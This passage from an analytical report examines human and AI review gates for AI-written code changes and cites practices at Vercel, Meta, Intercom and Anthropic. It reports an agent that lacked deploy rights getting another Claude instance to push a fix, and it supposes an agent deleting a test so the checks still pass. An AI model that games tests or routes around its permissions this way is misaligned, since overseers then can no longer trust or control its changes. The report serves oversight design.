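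A person should always review changes to the policy, its tests or the merge gate (the automated checks that decide whether a change can merge). If an agent deletes the test that checks that forbidden exports are denied, all the remaining tests will still pass. Companies disagree about whether changes to tests need human review. Vercel, a web-hosting company, counts them among the low-risk changes that an AI reviewer may approve (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*). Meta excludes automated tasks with "test" in their names, so that test infrastructure does not change without human oversight (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). Meta's rule is safer. A compromise would be to let agents add tests but require a person to approve any edit or deletion, although an added test may still accept incorrect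 behavior as correct.

The gate must also apply the rules that were in force before the change. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the manual for a check on GitHub pull requests, describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change and where Claude may approve it. The check applies the strictest matching rule. It reads the file from the repository's default branch, usually the main copy, so an agent cannot loosen the rules for a pull request by editing the file in that same pull request. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* tells teams to require approval from a code owner, the person or team responsible for the affected files.

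Restricting one agent's permissions may not be enough if it can ask another agent for help. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated incidents but could not deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude instance, which could write code, to push a fix. A required human review stopped the fix.

### Staged release and rollback

A team can limit the damage from a faulty change by releasing it gradually. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes how the team first puts a change behind a flag, a setting that turns a feature on or off. Anthropic's employees get the feature first, then customers on the "latest" channel, and then those on the "stable" channel. The change's author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can turn off the flag or revert the change.

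Relying on rollback works well for faults that people notice, such as crashes. A missing ownership check may leak one user's documents to another without causing errors or complaints, so nobody knows that a rollback is needed. The team can detect such a leak by planting documents with distinctive markers in the live service and raising an alert if one appears in a reply to the wrong user.

Releasing a feature to a few users may not protect the others. If the service enables a new export route for 1% of its users, including Bob, a missing permission check lets him export the documents of the other 99% too. The early stages of a release should therefore limit whose data the new code can reach, for example by running it on a copy of the service that contains only invented documents.

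Rolling back replaces the faulty code, but it does not reverse what the code has already done. If the service charged Alice twice, the team can refund her as long as the records show both charges. If the service sent Alice's lease to Bob, a rollback only prevents further leaks, because Bob already has the text. OpenReview repaired its search filter quickly, but somebody had already collected the names. Staged release can therefore make up for some of the missing evidence about ordinary faults, but for very little of the missing evidence about who can read private data.

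### A gate applied to 1,000 changes

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 40 lack a necessary authorisation check. A gate that catches 95% of such flaws blocks 38 of these changes and passes 2. If it also has a 5% false-alarm rate, it blocks 48 of the 960 good changes. The team merges 914 changes, and about 0.2% of them are flawed, compared with 4% without the gate.

Two flaws may still be too many when one is enough to expose every document. If the gate has an independent 95% chance of catching each flaw, the chance that at least one of the 40 gets through is

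1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

For a 95% chance of stopping all 40, the gate would have to catch 99.87% of flaws.

The assumed 95% detection rate is close to the share of seeded faults that Sion and April's two-phase verifier detected. But those faults were small edits to a correct program, whereas an agent may have left out a check entirely or misread the policy. The next table shows the results if the detection rate on real flaws is lower, using rates from studies described earlier and keeping the false-alarm rate at 5%.

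| Detection rate | Where a similar rate occurred | Flawed changes merged | Share of merged changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Seeded faults, two-phase verifier | 2 | 0.2% |
| 63% | Published access-control flaws, ABSENTIA | 15 | 1.6% |
| 25% | Hard-to-find faults, tests written from the task description | 30 | 3.2% |

None of these rates comes from a merge gate in use, so they show only how much depends on the assumption. A team can measure its own gate by running it on mutants and on access-control flaws from its past incidents.

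The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. The same two-phase verifier blocked 8 of 15 correct programs even after the researchers repaired their test harness. At that rate, the gate would block 512 good changes instead of 48, and the team would probably start ignoring it.

Sorting the changes first can reduce the risk. Suppose all 40 flawed changes are among 200 that add a route or query. People can then review those 200, and the team can merge the other 800 unread, but the result depends on how accurately the changes are sorted. Vercel's classifier, a language model that labels each change as high or low risk, labels 92% of security changes as high risk. If it labeled the same share of the 40 flawed changes as high risk, the team would still merge about 3 of them unread.

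### What organisations have done

Several companies let AI approve changes, mostly ones they consider low-risk. Vercel merges 58% of the pull requests in its largest repository without human review, but always requires it for changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure, and for changes to 100 or more files. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves more than 19% of changes in the company's two main code bases without a human reviewer, and that it does not approve large ones.

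Meta's system, RADAR, has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. An automated task, such as removing unused code, qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and people seldom rejected or reverted them. Each change must then pass three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude certain code, including code subject to the US law on financial reporting.
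2. A statistical model estimates the risk of an incident. Only the safest 20% of changes pass, or the safest 50% for tasks with a good record.
3. A language model reads the change and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every part of it is safe.

Approved changes wait for a set time before they merge, so that a person can still reject them.

Other companies keep a person involved at some point. Stark reports that a bot at the software company Ona has approved low-risk changes since March 2026, but a person clicks the merge button. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes an AI that is the only reviewer for some low-risk changes, while changes to how customers' data is kept separate need more than one reviewer. At Cloudflare, AI reviewers approve clean code and block merges that have serious security problems.

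Anthropic has become more permissive about letting Claude approve code changes. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a review product that would not approve changes, whereas Claude Approvals lets a team choose where Claude can do so. On the Claude Code team, a classifier determines whether zero, one or two people must approve a change, and changes to some paths always need human approval. Clinton adds that some code bases at Anthropic require human approval for every change. Tests of rules such as "user A can never read user B's data" trigger additional manual reviews, and people check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted toward risky changes.

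*AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends that people approve all changes, especially security-relevant ones. Most of these companies' rules also call for human approval of security-relevant changes.

Meta reports that changes reviewed by RADAR had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. However, RADAR selects changes predicted to be safe, so these rates would probably be lower even if its review did nothing. Adams and colleagues caution that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random. Intercom reports reverting 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones, but the two groups may also have contained different kinds of change.

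Vercel's comparison is closer because both groups contain only low-risk changes. None of the 671 changes that skipped review was reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. The true revert rate for changes that skipped review could still be as high as 0.6%. More importantly, a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a new route that lets Bob read Alice's lease but otherwise works counts as a success in all of these figures.

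Vercel's classifier can also overlook missing code. It must quote evidence from the changed lines before it assigns a risk level, and it rates a change "low" if it finds no evidence of risk. If the agent never wrote an ownership check, there is no line to quote. The classifier may still detect that a new route handles private data, but a fixed rule that sends every new route to a human reviewer would be more reliable.

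### What human reviewers miss

The main objection to requiring human review is that people also miss such flaws. Before Vercel introduced its classifier, people approved more than half of the pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. During the trial, one change caused an incident and was rolled back. The classifier had labelled it high-risk, but a person had approved it. O'Reilly describes a team whose reviewers skim most changes for obvious problems and assume the code works. In a routine authentication update, the team's AI reviewers caught a harmful side effect that people would probably have missed.

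Long changes make the problem worse. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* cites a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers found far fewer defects once they had read more than 200 to 400 lines in one sitting, or when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour.

Some of the evidence against human review is weaker than it looks. Intercom points out that people had approved every product change that caused an outage. That had to be true if every change needed a person's approval, and it doesn't show how many faults reviewers stopped. Clinton estimates that Anthropic's automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, but this also leaves out the bugs that people caught before release.

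Coding agents often ask the user for permission before they run a command. In a trial of this related task, an automated check caught more dangerous commands than people did, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) reports that the trial had 1,053 paid testers. Human review caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Users approve 97% of such requests, so many probably click without reading.

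A pull request reviewer has more time and context than someone answering a permission prompt, so 13.6% may be too low for code review. People can do much better when they know what to look for. In the earlier comparison on GitHub Copilot's programs, people looking for a particular weakness found it four times as often as an automatic analyser did. None of these figures measures how often a reviewer notices a missing ownership check in an ordinary pull request.

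If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the 40 flawed changes, about 35 would get through, more than any gate in the table misses. A team shouldn't assume that human approval makes a change safe, but the low rate doesn't justify relying on an untested gate either. A reviewer who catches half of the flaws a gate misses would prevent 15 leaks if the gate misses 30, but only one if it misses 2. Human review is most useful where the gate is weakest, which is probably on new routes and unclear policies.

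Reviewing fewer changes may also improve the reviews. At Vercel, pull requests per reviewer fell from 13 a week to just over 5, and the share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, based on 261 high-risk changes. The visible risk labels may have contributed by showing reviewers where to look. For the documents service, a reviewer with more time could start with the policy table and its denial tests, which are short enough to read in one sitting.
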